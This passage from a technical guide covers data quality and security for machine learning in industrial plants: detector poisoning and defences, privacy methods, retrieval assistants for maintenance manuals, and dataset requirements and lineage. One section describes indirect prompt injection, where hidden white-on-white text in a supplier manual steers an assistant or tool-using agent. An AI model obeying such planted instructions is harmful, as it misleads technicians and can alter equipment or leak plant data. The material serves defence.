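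Running a short-window and a long-window detector together worked better than running either alone. On artificial signals, an attacker needed 62 tampered samples to hide the larger of two changes from the pair, compared with eight and five to hide it from the single detectors. But if either detector can raise the alarm, operators have to deal with the false alarms of both.

Active control makes tampering even harder. In *Practical Evaluation of ICS Attack Detectors Poisoning*, Kravchik et al. repeated the experiment on a simulated chemical plant, where the controllers react to every false reading. The controllers corrected small and medium changes, and large changes tripped the safety limits immediately. Kravchik et al. still poisoned the detector in all four scenarios, again assuming that the attacker had complete knowledge of the plant and the detector.

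### Inspecting data before training

A plant can also try to keep tampered data out of the training set. The simplest defence is to use software to filter out suspicious records before each round of training. Filtering works best against records that look unlike the rest. A filter trained on old data may already treat tampered records as normal, and a strict filter may delete the archive's few records of real faults. Checksums and digital signatures can reveal later changes to a file, but they cannot show that the original sensor reading was correct.

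Independent measurements can expose a false reading that looks normal by itself. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensor readings, such as temperature or vibration, or against their own senses. Such comparisons can also protect training data, as in the earlier check of a tank's level against its flow meters. *BALLAST* (2026), which describes a defence for industrial control systems, reports that adding an independent physics check to a learned model cut the success rate of poisoning from 78.5% to 12.1%.

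Physical checks work only where the plant has enough sensors. Without a meter on the tank's outlet, a flat level could mean that the outflow equals the inflow. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) states that, in water systems, a check can exclude only data that contradict a relation between installed sensors. The paper tested a gate that rejects a batch of data if more than 1% of it breaks such a relation. A day of readings taken every 10 seconds could therefore include 86 bad ones and still pass. An intruder who knows the relations can also make the false data obey them, but in the paper's tests this requirement alone removed a substantial share of the damage.

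Ensembles combine several models in the hope that tampering will affect only some of them. Using different types of model seems to help. In 70 tests on artificial signals, Kravchik et al. took data designed to poison an autoencoder and applied it to a convolutional network, another kind of neural network. The poisoning never prevented the network from detecting the attack. However, the network's error during the attack fell by about as much as the autoencoder's, so its safety margin shrank. An ensemble also gives little protection if all its models learn from the same tampered export.

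Delaying the use of new data gives people time to find tampering. The NSA recommends that collectors of public datasets freeze edits long enough for reviewers to check them before publishing a copy. A plant could hold new readings for 60 days before training on them. In that time, a laboratory result or a calibration might reveal that a sensor was giving false readings. An intruder would also have to stay unnoticed for longer, and normal changes in the process might make the tampered data less effective.

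New data have to be held back from retraining for longer than it takes to get the correct labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on systems that make risk decisions, warns that when these labels arrive late, poisoned data can enter retraining before anyone detects them. If a plant confirms faults only at a 90-day inspection, a 60-day hold is too short. A longer hold leaves the model further behind changes in the process, and it achieves nothing if nobody examines the data in the meantime.

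### How a model retains confidential plant data

Plant data can also leave the site inside a model trained on it. CISA and its partners warn that temperatures, pressures and flows can reveal intellectual property and patterns of activity. A series of reactor temperatures may amount to a recipe, and flow rates may show when a factory is running at full capacity.

How much training data a model retains depends on its form. The tank alarm stores only its limit of 2.30 m, which is the mean plus three standard deviations. A nearest-neighbour detector stores training readings, so anyone who copies the model also copies them. A neural network does not store a list of readings, but it can still reveal information about them. For example, an autoencoder's errors indicate which combinations of temperature and pressure the plant normally uses. Working back from a model's outputs to its training data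 in this way is called model inversion. In a related technique, membership inference, someone tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, such as the record of an accident that the company never made public.

### What reduces the risk

The surest protection is to leave out data that the model does not need. CISA and its partners advise against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially models hosted by outside parties. They give priority to protecting network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information, which stay useful to an attacker for years. They also suggest sending data out of the OT network to the AI system instead of giving the system lasting access to the network.

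Contracts can limit what a supplier does with the data it receives. CISA and its partners recommend a policy on where the supplier stores the data, how it transmits and encrypts them, and whether it may train models on them. They also suggest asking whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the supplier. But a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government, and a contract cannot remove information that a model has already learned. The NSA recommends classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input. By the same reasoning, the model file deserves as much protection as the records used to train it.

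Data masking replaces sensitive values with realistic false ones while preserving their distribution. This protects names and serial numbers well. It is less useful for process data, because the distribution itself may be the secret. If the masked temperatures still cluster around 80 °C, anyone who sees them can infer that the recipe uses about that temperature.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise so that changing any one record alters the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. For example, a plant might publish the average of 1,000 tank levels between 0 and 3 m, with ε = 0.1:

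- One reading can move the average by at most 3/1,000 = 0.003 m.
- A standard method adds noise with an average size of 0.003/0.1 = 0.03 m, which is tolerable.
- If the plant wants to hide a whole production batch of 100 readings, the possible shift is 0.3 m and the noise averages 3 m, as much as the whole range of levels.

The NSA notes this trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Plants face a further problem, because differential privacy hides the contribution of one record or batch but not a pattern that all of them share. If a plant wants to keep secret the level at which it always runs the tank, an average accurate enough to be useful will still reveal it.

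In federated learning, each plant trains on its own data and sends only model parameters to a central system, which combines them. The raw readings stay on site, but the parameters can carry information about them, and the NSA recommends adding encrypted methods of joint computation. Federated learning also makes poisoning harder to find, because the central system cannot inspect the readings behind the parameters it receives. The data therefore have to be checked at each plant, and one plant's tampered records can affect the shared model.

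## Manuals, logs and work orders read by language models

A language model can pick up wrong information from its training data and from the documents it reads while answering a question. Plants give these models their manuals, maintenance logs and work orders because a general model has not learned the details of one company's equipment.

### How an assistant answers a question

Most assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the plant's documents and passes the best matches to a language model together with the question. Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, tested this method for the shipbuilder Fincantieri on a system with more than 100 manuals, each containing hundreds of procedures. It works as follows:

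- A program splits each document into passages. Rossi and colleagues tried lengths of 400, 800 and 1,000 characters.
- An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program stores the lists in an index.
- When a technician asks a question, the program converts it in the same way and finds the closest passages, in this case the best four.
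- The program puts these passages and the question into the language model's input, and the model writes an answer.

An agent is a language model that can also call tools, for instance to query the historian or open a work order.

The passages affect the answer without any training, so mistakes in them are easier to undo than those in a trained model. Deleting the overfill records did not change the learned tank alarm, but once someone deletes a wrong page from the index, the assistant stops using it from the next question on. But a wrong page also takes effect as soon as someone adds it, with no training run or acceptance test in between.

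### A torque value from the wrong revision

Suppose the casing bolts of pump P-204 are 12 mm in diameter and should each be under a tension of 30 kN. A torque T produces a tension of about T / (K × d), where d is the bolt's diameter and K depends on friction. Revision C of the manual specifies a torque of 72 N·m for plain bolts, which have K = 0.20. The maker then switched to coated bolts, which have less friction (K = 0.12), so revision D specifies 43 N·m. P-204 received coated bolts at its last overhaul.

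- A technician asks the assistant for the torque of the casing bolts on P-204.
- The index contains both revisions. The two passages differ only in the number and a remark about the coating, so their similarity scores are almost equal, and the one from revision C happens to come first.
- The model answers "72 N·m" and links to the passage. The technician opens the link, sees the same number and sets the wrench.
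- Each bolt is now under a tension of 72 / (0.12 × 0.012) = 50,000 N, or 50 kN. A bolt of this size in a common steel grade (class 8.8) can carry about 49 kN without stretching permanently. The bolts may stretch, and the joint may leak weeks later.

The model copied the number correctly, so software that compares the answer with its source would find nothing wrong.

Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, measured this kind of error with 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents. For one question that named version 2.0 of a programming library, an ordinary search ranked the page for 2.0 last of seven. Ordinary search led to correct answers for 34% to 58% of the questions, depending on the language model, compared with 84% to 94% for a system that keeps track of versions. Much of the gain came from the simple step of identifying the document and version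 first and then searching only there. With one model, this step alone raised accuracy to 85.5%.

Results may differ for plant manuals. Technicians seldom name a revision in their questions, and the newest revision is not always the right one for the machine. For example, if the neighbouring pump still has plain bolts, tightening them to 43 N·m would produce only 18 kN of tension, and the joint could leak. The filter therefore needs a register of which revision applies to each machine.

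### Similar machines, lost units and contradictory work orders

The assistant can also retrieve a procedure for a different machine. Companies interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) reported that some product pages are too similar to tell apart reliably, and that the same abbreviation can mean different things in different documents. At Fincantieri, many procedures list the same symptoms. The right passage was among the top four results in 41% of searches when the question used the manual's terms, and in 19% when it used more general synonyms.

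Exact matching helps with equipment numbers, because a search based on meaning scores "P-204" and "P-240" as very similar. *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at Bosch that requires an exact match for items such as component numbers and uses similarity only for free text, such as fault descriptions. On 26 test questions, the assistant ranked the right document first 25 times, compared with 16 for the ordinary search. The ordinary search had the right document in its first three results 24 times, so a technician who saw all three would usually have found it.

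Splitting a document into passages can separate a number from its meaning. If a table's heading gives the unit and the passage contains only the row "casing bolts, 43", the model has to infer the unit. Someone who took 43 N·m for 43 pound-feet would apply 36% too much torque. One remedy is to retrieve whole pages as images. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and Nanda, 2026) did this with the maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft, and achieved 93.37% recall in the first five search results. The test questions were synthetic and may be easier than technicians' own.

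Current models read tables well if the system keeps the tables intact. *GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 150 questions about the US manual of road signs and signals, a long engineering standard full of tables and drawings. Claude Fable 5 earned full credit on 90% of the questions about tables but only 75% of those about plain text. Most of the lost points were for leaving out definitions, exceptions, quantities, thresholds or citations, and few were for wrong conclusions. An omission can still be dangerous. For example, P-204's manual specifies 72 N·m only for plain bolts, so the answer "Tighten to 72 N·m" is incorrect if it leaves out that condition.

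Work orders can contradict each other because several people and systems write them. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) lists manufacturers' alerts, statistical anomalies, engineers' requests and technicians' repair records as sources that are hard to link. One order for P-204 might record that bolts were tightened to 72 N·m, and a later one that new bolts were tightened to 43 N·m. A search that matches orders only by meaning does not account for which one is more recent.

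If a pump's seal failed seven times last year and the search returns only four work orders, the language model cannot count all seven failures. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) found that agents miscounted events and invented equipment identifiers and sensor readings. The paper attributes many of these errors to poor access to data, since an ordinary database query can count and join records exactly.

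### When no document has the answer

If the right document is missing, a model may invent an answer. In *LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise* (2025), a commercial model recommended a nickel coating for titanium fasteners on the Boeing 787, which violated three aerospace standards.

Rossi and colleagues removed procedures from the index and then asked the models about them. Between 52% and 72% of the answers were wrong, depending on how much was missing and how well the question was worded. When the procedure was present and the model was given a precise question and the name of the manual, only 8% were wrong. The study used small models that run on a company's own computers, and larger models would probably do better. Some answers were useful even without the procedure because the model adapted a similar one. Such answers could help in an emergency but are hard to distinguish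 from bad guesses.

A model can also choose a real step that does not fit the situation. *DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 50 industrial troubleshooting flowcharts, using simulated conversations with an operator. In half of the conversations, the operator said something that the flowchart did not cover. The models had instructions to recognise this and name no step. They invented a step in 2.2% to 8.6% of these cases, but chose an existing, unsuitable step in 15.7% to 67.4%. An operator who looked up such an unsuitable step would find it in the official procedure.

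Most of those models are now old. In the test by Azad and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 was correct on all 30 questions that the manual could not answer, although the tasks also differ. Gil de Avalle and colleagues found that every model did best on unrelated questions, with the best model recognising 98.5% of them, and worst on symptoms that resembled the flowchart's wording but had no branch in it. A technician is more likely to report such a symptom than to ask something unrelated.

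### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives the technician's question and the retrieved passages as one stretch of text, and may treat a sentence in a passage as an instruction. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection, in which attackers exploit this by placing instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will later read. Unlike poisoning, the attack requires no access to the training data.

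For example, a supplier's manual might contain an instruction, in white type on a white page, to report that P-204 no longer needs seal inspections. The technician cannot see the instruction, but the program that extracts the text passes it to the assistant. An assistant that only writes answers could then give bad advice. An agent with tools could also change files, run commands or send confidential data to the attacker.

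Manuals consist largely of commands, so filtering out every command would remove most of their content. "Close valve V-12 before opening the casing" is a legitimate instruction to a technician, but an agent that can operate valves might carry it out when it was only supposed to look up the procedure.

*NetInjectBench* (2026), a test for agents that manage computer networks, examines whether an agent refrains from using its tools when the only authorisation is in a ticket, log or similar text. In a plant, the words "approved by the shift manager" in a work order don't prove that the manager approved the work, so the agent's software should look for the approval in the permit system, which the agent cannot edit.

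### Industrial test results

Two further tests measure diagnosis more than search. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) has 6,690 multiple-choice questions based on 118 expert rules for equipment such as chillers and boilers. Each question gives the condition that triggered an alarm, and the model has to select the right maintenance action or the one that does not belong. *FactoryBench* (2026) has a harder task at its highest level, where the model has to name the cause of a fault and write repair steps that follow the manufacturer's documents.

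| Test | Task | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azad and colleagues | Answer 150 questions from an engineering standard | Claude Fable 5 | Full credit on 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answer 23 maintenance questions from plant records | GPT-4.5 with the Bosch search | 84.1% of experts' points |
| Gil de Avalle and colleagues | Notice that a flowchart does not cover a report | Llama 3.3 70B | 81.3% |
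| De Silva and colleagues | Choose a maintenance action | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| *FactoryBench* | Name the cause and write the repair steps | GPT-5.1 | 21.5% |

Only the first row is for a model from the second half of 2026, so the best models can probably do better now than the other rows show. But Azad and colleagues used a single edition of one manual, and Gil de Avalle and colleagues gave the models the correct flowchart, so neither score includes the risk of using a wrong revision.

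In De Silva's test, GPT-5.4 (73.3%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.7%) did about as well as the leader. Nine practitioners averaged 45.0%, which suggests that the questions require specialist knowledge. The team then reversed the comparisons in the rules, so that "above 80°F" became "below 80°F", and added the option "none of the above". Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the old answer 63% of the time, apparently because it recognised the type of rule without checking the condition.

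Agents also have to find the data. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides a simulated store of sensor data and more than 140 human-written questions about realistic industrial cases. The paper reports that users have submitted more than 500 agents.

The best evidence from daily use comes from the Bosch assistant, which ran on a production line for eight months and gave 10,664 answers. Users flagged 529 of them, and experts confirmed that 400 were wrong, which is 3.75% of all answers. Nobody checked the unflagged answers, and users could easily miss an error such as a torque value with a working link to the wrong document revision. If users noticed only one wrong answer in four, the true error rate would be about 15%.

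### Safety decisions and supervised use

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies advised that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because a plausible but false answer could lead operators into unsafe conditions. The results above support this advice. Even 96% accuracy would be far too low for a safety function, and nobody has shown that the errors are harmless.

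The same agencies accept AI as support for people's decisions. They argue that operators can add context and catch errors, and that staying involved keeps them in practice for emergencies. A plant can send an assistant's recommendations through its existing process for approving changes. According to Ha and colleagues, technicians often avoid the maintenance manual because it is slow to search under a tight schedule. A supervised assistant that finds the right page in seconds could therefore make the work safer.

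It is hard to say when advice becomes a decision. The technician at P-204 formally made the decision, but had only the assistant's answer and the page it linked to as information. A person who checks an answer only against the model's own source is a weak safeguard. The agencies also warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

### Controls on documents and actions

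The most useful control for the torque example is one approved source for each document. The plant builds the index only from its document-control system and leaves out email attachments and copies on shared drives. When an engineer approves revision D, that approval also updates the register of machines and removes revision C from the index, unless some machines still need that revision.

Expiry dates flag documents that may be out of date even though nobody has formally replaced them. A temporary instruction to run a pump at reduced speed might expire after 30 days, and a manual might expire unless its owner confirms it every two years. Once a document has expired, the assistant should name the person to ask instead of quoting it. The assistant should still include expired documents in its search, because otherwise the model might substitute a similar procedure or invent one.

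Each answer should show the revision and the machines it covers, for example "43 N·m, revision D, coated bolts, P-204". Stuhlmann and colleagues recommend showing the source and version of every passage, and Rossi and colleagues conclude that an assistant must always return its sources. Software can also reject references to sections, figures or tables that do not exist, as Azad and colleagues' system does. This catches invented references, but a reference to revision C would still pass because that document exists.

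Read-only access limits the harm a hidden instruction can do. An agent that has no tool for opening a valve cannot open one, whatever instructions a manual contains. CISA and its partners also recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs under its own identity, so that investigators can later separate its actions from those of people. Even with both measures in place, the agent can still give a technician wrong advice.

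A person therefore has to check the answer against something the assistant did not supply before anyone changes equipment. At P-204, the technician could have compared the coating on the bolts with the parts list from the last overhaul. This check takes a minute and would have shown that 72 N·m was meant for different bolts.

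## Setting requirements for a dataset and keeping its records

A plant can prevent some of the faults described so far by writing down what a dataset must contain before anyone collects it. It can trace many others through the data's lineage, the record of where the data came from and every change made to them. Because training data supply much of a model's specification, *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, by Banks and Ashmore, identifies nine areas in which a safety argument needs confidence in the data.

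### From a hazard to a data requirement

Suppose a camera watches the floor in front of a press, and a model has to stop the press when a person comes near. Engineers can work from the hazard to the data in four steps:

- *Hazard.* Somebody reaches the moving press because the model missed them.
- *Safety requirement.* People walk at about 1.6 m/s. If the model takes 0.3 seconds to respond and the press takes 0.5 seconds to stop, a person covers 1.28 m in the meantime. With some margin, the model has to detect anyone who comes within 1.5 m.
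- *Model requirement.* The model may miss at most 5% of approaches. That is a loose limit, acceptable here only because a light curtain also stops the press.
- *Data requirement.* The images must come from the same type of camera at the same height, and show people up to 3 m away in every condition in which they work there.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through a longer chain of requirements for a vehicle that must recognise stop signs. A safety analysis first sets how many signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. From that limit, Hawkins derives a requirement to detect a sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 m, then a minimum model score (mean average precision) of 0.90, and finally five data requirements.

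Meaning can get lost at each step. The vehicle needs the sign's position to within 1.2 m, but the model's score measures how well two boxes overlap in a picture, so the developers have to show that a score of 0.90 guarantees that accuracy. Hawkins's requirement on false detections is also ambiguously worded and can be read as allowing them in up to 99% of frames. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example and clearly sets the limit at 1%.

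### Why 240 combinations are already too many

The phrase "every condition in which they work there" is too vague to check. For the press, the engineers might list four lighting levels (daylight, lamps, dim light, glare), five postures (standing, walking, bending, kneeling, lying), three kinds of clothing (dark overalls, light coat, high-visibility vest) and four degrees of occlusion, from fully visible to three-quarters hidden. These make 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 240 combinations.

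Each combination needs enough test examples of its own. By the rule of three, 60 independent examples without a miss support a miss rate below 5%, so a test set covering all 240 combinations needs 14,400. Independent examples come from different people on different occasions, so a six-second walk past the camera, filmed at 10 frames a second, gives 60 frames but counts as roughly one example.

Staging 14,400 examples at five minutes each would take 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks, not including the time for the training data. Adding three levels of dust on the lens and two camera positions would raise the number of combinations to 1,440 and the staging time to 7,200 hours. Hawkins's list of six road conditions has 1,728 combinations, although some of them cannot occur. One image of each of the 43 classes of sign in every combination would take 74,304 images, more than the roughly 52,000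 in the example's whole collection. Paterson and colleagues say that complete coverage is unlikely to be possible for most real systems.

Covering every pair of conditions, rather than every full combination, can reduce the work. Twenty well-chosen combinations are enough for every lighting level to occur with every posture, every posture with every kind of clothing, and so on. With 60 examples of each, the test set shrinks to 1,200. It could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as when a person is kneeling, wearing dark overalls and half hidden.

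Another way is to narrow the operating domain. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which describes an emergency braking system tested in simulation, restricts its domain to clear days on rural roads with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The plant could install lamps that keep the light at the press constant, which would leave 60 combinations. It would then need a light sensor that stops the press when a lamp fails, because the model would not be trained for the dark.

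### Using hazard analysis to set priorities

Most plants will have to accept thin coverage somewhere in their data, and hazard analysis helps them decide where. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the process industries, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a design. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to datasets. For the press, "no" might lead the team to ask what happens if the data contain no kneeling people, and "wrong" might lead them to ask what happens if annotators label half-hidden people as background. People kneel at a press to clear a jam, with their hands near the tool, so missing examples of kneeling are more serious than missing examples of light coats.

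The same paper describes three other methods. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to causes such as a gap in the data. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from a possible defect, such as a labelling error, and works forward to its effects. System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe interactions between parts that each work correctly. HAZOP depends heavily on the participants' judgment, and failure mode analysis can miss failures that are dangerous only in combination. Data safety guidance from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) has its own HAZOP guidewords for data, including "insufficient", and combines severity and likelihood into a data assurance level.

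Tests on an early version of the model can show which conditions are hard for it. In *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting*, Steckhan, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this for a camera that detects hands at a dimension saw, a large saw for cutting panels. They used an image generator to add one difficulty at a time to real pictures and ran the detector on the results.

| Change to the picture | Increase in the false-negative rate |
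|---|---|
| Heavy sawdust | 39 percentage points |
| Cut-resistant gloves | 27 points |
| Low light | 20 points |
| Motion blur | 1 point |

Based on these figures, the next day of photography should focus on sawdust and gloves, and motion blur can be left for later. The ranking is more useful than the exact numbers, because the generator may have altered the hands in other ways too and the paper doesn't report how many images each figure is based on.

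For the press, the analysis might pick out 30 combinations and give each 300 test examples, enough to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%. The other 210 combinations might get ten each, for a total of 11,100 examples. Ten examples would be enough to reveal a combination that the model always misses. But a model that misses one person in five would still pass a test of ten about 11% of the time, and the plant should record that it has accepted this risk.

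### The dataset life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

The most detailed rules for datasets come from the car industry. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It requires developers to define a life cycle for their datasets, analyse how gaps in the data could violate a safety requirement, and trace each dataset requirement to the safety requirement behind it.

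Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, explain the life cycle as a V-model. One side of the V runs down from requirements through design to implementation, and the other runs back up through checks on that work. For the press, the phases would be:

- *Requirements.* State the conditions and the number of examples for each.
- *Design.* Decide which examples to photograph and which to simulate, and what information to store with each image.
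- *Implementation.* Collect, clean and label the images.
- *Verification.* Check the data against the written requirements, for instance by counting the approaches by kneeling people.
- *Validation.* Find out whether the data suit their purpose, for instance by testing a model trained on them at the real press.
- *Maintenance.* Update the data when the workplace, the risks or the requirements change.

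Safety analysis runs alongside the first three phases and can add requirements at any time. If, after the photographers have finished, the HAZOP team identifies a new hazard, such as a worker crouching behind a pallet, the dataset returns to the previous phase.

The paper also gives sample requirements with tests. One requires at least 10,000 annotated images for training and validation. A set of 10,000 passes, while a set of 9,999 fails, as does a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated. Such tests are easy to automate but have little to do with safety. At 10 frames a second, a video of one man standing in front of the press would reach 10,000 images in about 17 minutes. A requirement that counts independent examples in each combination is harder to check but much more informative.

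Their advice on compression is more directly useful to plants. They suggest training one model on the original data and another on the compressed data, comparing the results, and testing rare dangerous cases separately. An engineer could use the same comparison to choose a data historian's settings.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers only road vehicles, so a factory cannot claim conformity with it. ISO decided in February 2026 to revise the document, and in March dropped a plan for a second part in the same format. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of a full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. Both are also limited to road vehicles, but a plant can use the method.

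### AMLAS and the ISO/IEC 5259 series

AMLAS, a cross-industry method from the University of York, guides developers in building a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The method's data requirements cover four properties that come from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019).

| Property | What it means | Example for the press |
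|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the intended use | All images come from the installed type of camera at its working height |
| Completeness | The data cover the operating domain | All priority combinations have 300 independent examples |
| Accuracy | Measurements and labels are right | The box around a person includes the hidden parts |
| Balance | Each class has enough examples | Images with people are not swamped by images of an empty floor |

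Completeness and balance are easy to confuse. A developer can check balance by looking only at the dataset, but has to compare the dataset with the workplace to check completeness. A dataset with equal numbers of empty and occupied scenes is balanced, but it is incomplete if people kneel in the workplace and no scene shows anyone kneeling.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires a report that justifies the data requirements and a log of the decisions made while collecting, processing and adding data. It also requires a separate set of verification data, gathered by people who look for realistic ways to make the model fail. The developers must not see this set, because they could then correct the model's errors on those examples without fixing the underlying weakness. The set need not be balanced, and Hawkins fills it with difficult cases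 such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies AMLAS in full. A table links 12 model requirements to 19 data requirements, so an engineer who changes one requirement can see which data to review. The example also shows that a simulator can limit how well a dataset meets its requirements. The dataset should represent both sexes fairly, but all the children in the simulator's catalogue are boys and all the road workers are men.

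Developers can also satisfy a requirement without solving the problem behind it. The vehicle in Hawkins's example is for British roads, but the images come from Germany. Deleting the signs that Britain does not use meets the requirement that every sign in the data be British, but the data still lack British signs that Germany does not use. The developers also merge some wildlife warnings into one class because there are too few pictures of each. This balances the classes, but the model can no longer distinguish a deer warning from a toad warning.

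The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in any sector. Its second part defines measures that express a property as a number, such as the share of records with no missing values. Its third part, published in 2024, sets requirements for an organisation's data quality management. The series is closer to everyday data management than to hazard analysis, and its terms can mislead people who know AMLAS. Completeness in the series mainly concerns missing values, records and labels, so a table with every cell filled can score 100% even if it contains only steady operation. Under AMLAS, that table would be incomplete. Abbaspour and colleagues describe completeness in ISO/PAS 8800 as including both meanings. A plant that uses more than one of these documents should record which meaning it uses.

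A plant cannot use any of them to determine how much data is enough. Paterson and colleagues list how to justify the four properties from a safety perspective among the open questions.

### What to record about a dataset

Much of the information about a dataset is available only on the day of collection. Nobody can work out two years later whether a lens was dirty. For the press, the record could be built up in this order:

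- *Collection conditions.* Note the site, machine, camera, mounting height, date, lighting and a code for each person, so that developers can later keep all images of one person on the same side of the test split.
- *Calibration state.* Note when a technician last calibrated the camera and what changed. For a thermometer, this entry would explain the 0.8 °C step that a recalibration leaves in the historian. Process data also need the deadband and compression settings.
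- *Label instructions.* Keep the exact text that the annotators followed, with its version number, their codes and how they settled disagreements. One version might tell them to ignore a person of whom only an arm is visible, and the next might not.
- *Processing.* Keep the scripts that filtered, resized or filled in the data. The NSA recommends storing each lasting change, such as a cropped image, as a new entry with a description of what changed.
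- *Version.* Give each release of the dataset a number and never alter it afterwards. A correction makes a new version.
- *Hash.* Compute a cryptographic hash of every file, a short string that changes completely if even one pixel does. Then compute a hash of the list of hashes, which identifies the whole version.
- *Signature.* The person responsible signs that last hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without a signature, an intruder who changed a file could simply replace its hash as well.
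- *Link to the model.* Store the hash of the dataset version with the hash of the model file, the version of the training code, the settings and the random seed.

The last entry is the one plants will need in an emergency. Suppose an auditor finds that the third version of the label instructions told annotators to ignore people who were mostly hidden. The lineage shows that annotators used those instructions for 1,300 images, that these images are in dataset versions 5 to 7, and that the models at two of the plant's nine presses were trained on version 6. The plant can take those two models out of service that afternoon. Without the lineage, it would have to suspect all nine or guess which were affected.

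### The ten practices of the May 2025 guidance

The NSA and its partners wrote their guidance mainly for defence suppliers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources and track where data come from, in a signed ledger to which entries can be added but not altered unnoticed.
2. Check hashes to detect changes in storage and in transit.
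3. Sign the original data, and have whoever makes a revision sign it. The signatures should resist quantum computers.
4. Process data on trusted computers in a network that checks every request for access, even from inside.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and restrict access accordingly.
6. Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
7. Use storage devices certified to the US cryptographic standard FIPS 140-3.
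8. Consider privacy techniques, including the data masking, differential privacy and federated learning discussed earlier.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or scrapping them.
10. Keep reassessing the risks to data security.

Only the first practice deals directly with whether the data were correct to begin with. Most of the others protect the data from people who should not read or change them. The security agencies also recommend checking a database's certificate at the start of each training run. If the check fails, the plant should abort the run and audit the whole database.

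The later chapters, on the data supply chain, malicious changes and drift, give more attention to ordinary errors. They recommend checking that the descriptions stored with the data are complete, auditing training data regularly and removing duplicates. Removing duplicates requires care in a plant, because hours of steady operation produce many nearly identical readings, and deleting them changes what the model learns about normal operation. In the tank alarm described earlier, removing repeated readings near the average would increase the standard deviation and so raise the alarm limit.

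The agencies also advise buyers to ask suppliers to certify formally that their data and models are free from known compromised data. Such a certificate gives limited assurance because it covers only known problems, so a supplier who has never looked for tampering could sign it honestly.

### Why a signature cannot show that data are true

Suppose a reactor is at 80.0 °C but a faulty thermometer reports 79.2 °C. A device at the plant computes a hash of the reading and signs it. Ten years later, an engineer recomputes the hash, finds that it matches, and correctly concludes that nobody has changed the reading. But the check only compares the stored reading with the one that was signed, so it cannot detect that the thermometer was wrong.

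Content credentials are signed information about the origin and edits of a picture or other file. The NSA likewise says that they give context for judging authenticity but cannot show on their own whether the content is "true".

A signature also can reveal only changes made after signing. If the plant signs its data when it exports them, data altered earlier in the historian will still carry a valid signature. Signing closer to the sensor narrows this gap, though many older instruments cannot sign data. Anyone who steals the private key can also create valid signatures for false data.

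Signatures are still useful for finding honest mistakes, because an investigator can see who made each correction and ask them about it. But the investigator needs an independent measurement to find out whether 79.2 was right.

### Audits, corrections and deletion

Datasets need maintenance for as long as models trained on them are in use. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026), a European survey, describes the life of a dataset as a continuous cycle and notes that engineers spend a great deal of time cleaning and preparing data, often with little recognition.

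Audits work best if they sample by condition. Suppose 40 of 10,000 labels are wrong, all for kneeling people who are half hidden. A random sample of 200 labels would contain none of the errors about 45% of the time. If the auditor instead checks ten labels from each priority combination of conditions, errors that fill one combination will be hard to miss.

A correction should create a new version of the dataset, with a note explaining the change and a list of the models trained on the old version. Overwriting the old version would break the link between those models and their data. After a correction, the plant has to decide whether the error is serious enough to retrain the models.

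Removing an obsolete record from the active dataset is a separate decision from deleting it. If the plant replaces the press's yellow guard with a transparent one, pictures of the old guard no longer match the workplace, and the next training set should probably leave most of them out. But some may be worth keeping as the only pictures of a person crawling under the guard. A sensible minimum is to keep each dataset version until the last model trained on it is out of service and will no longer need investigating.

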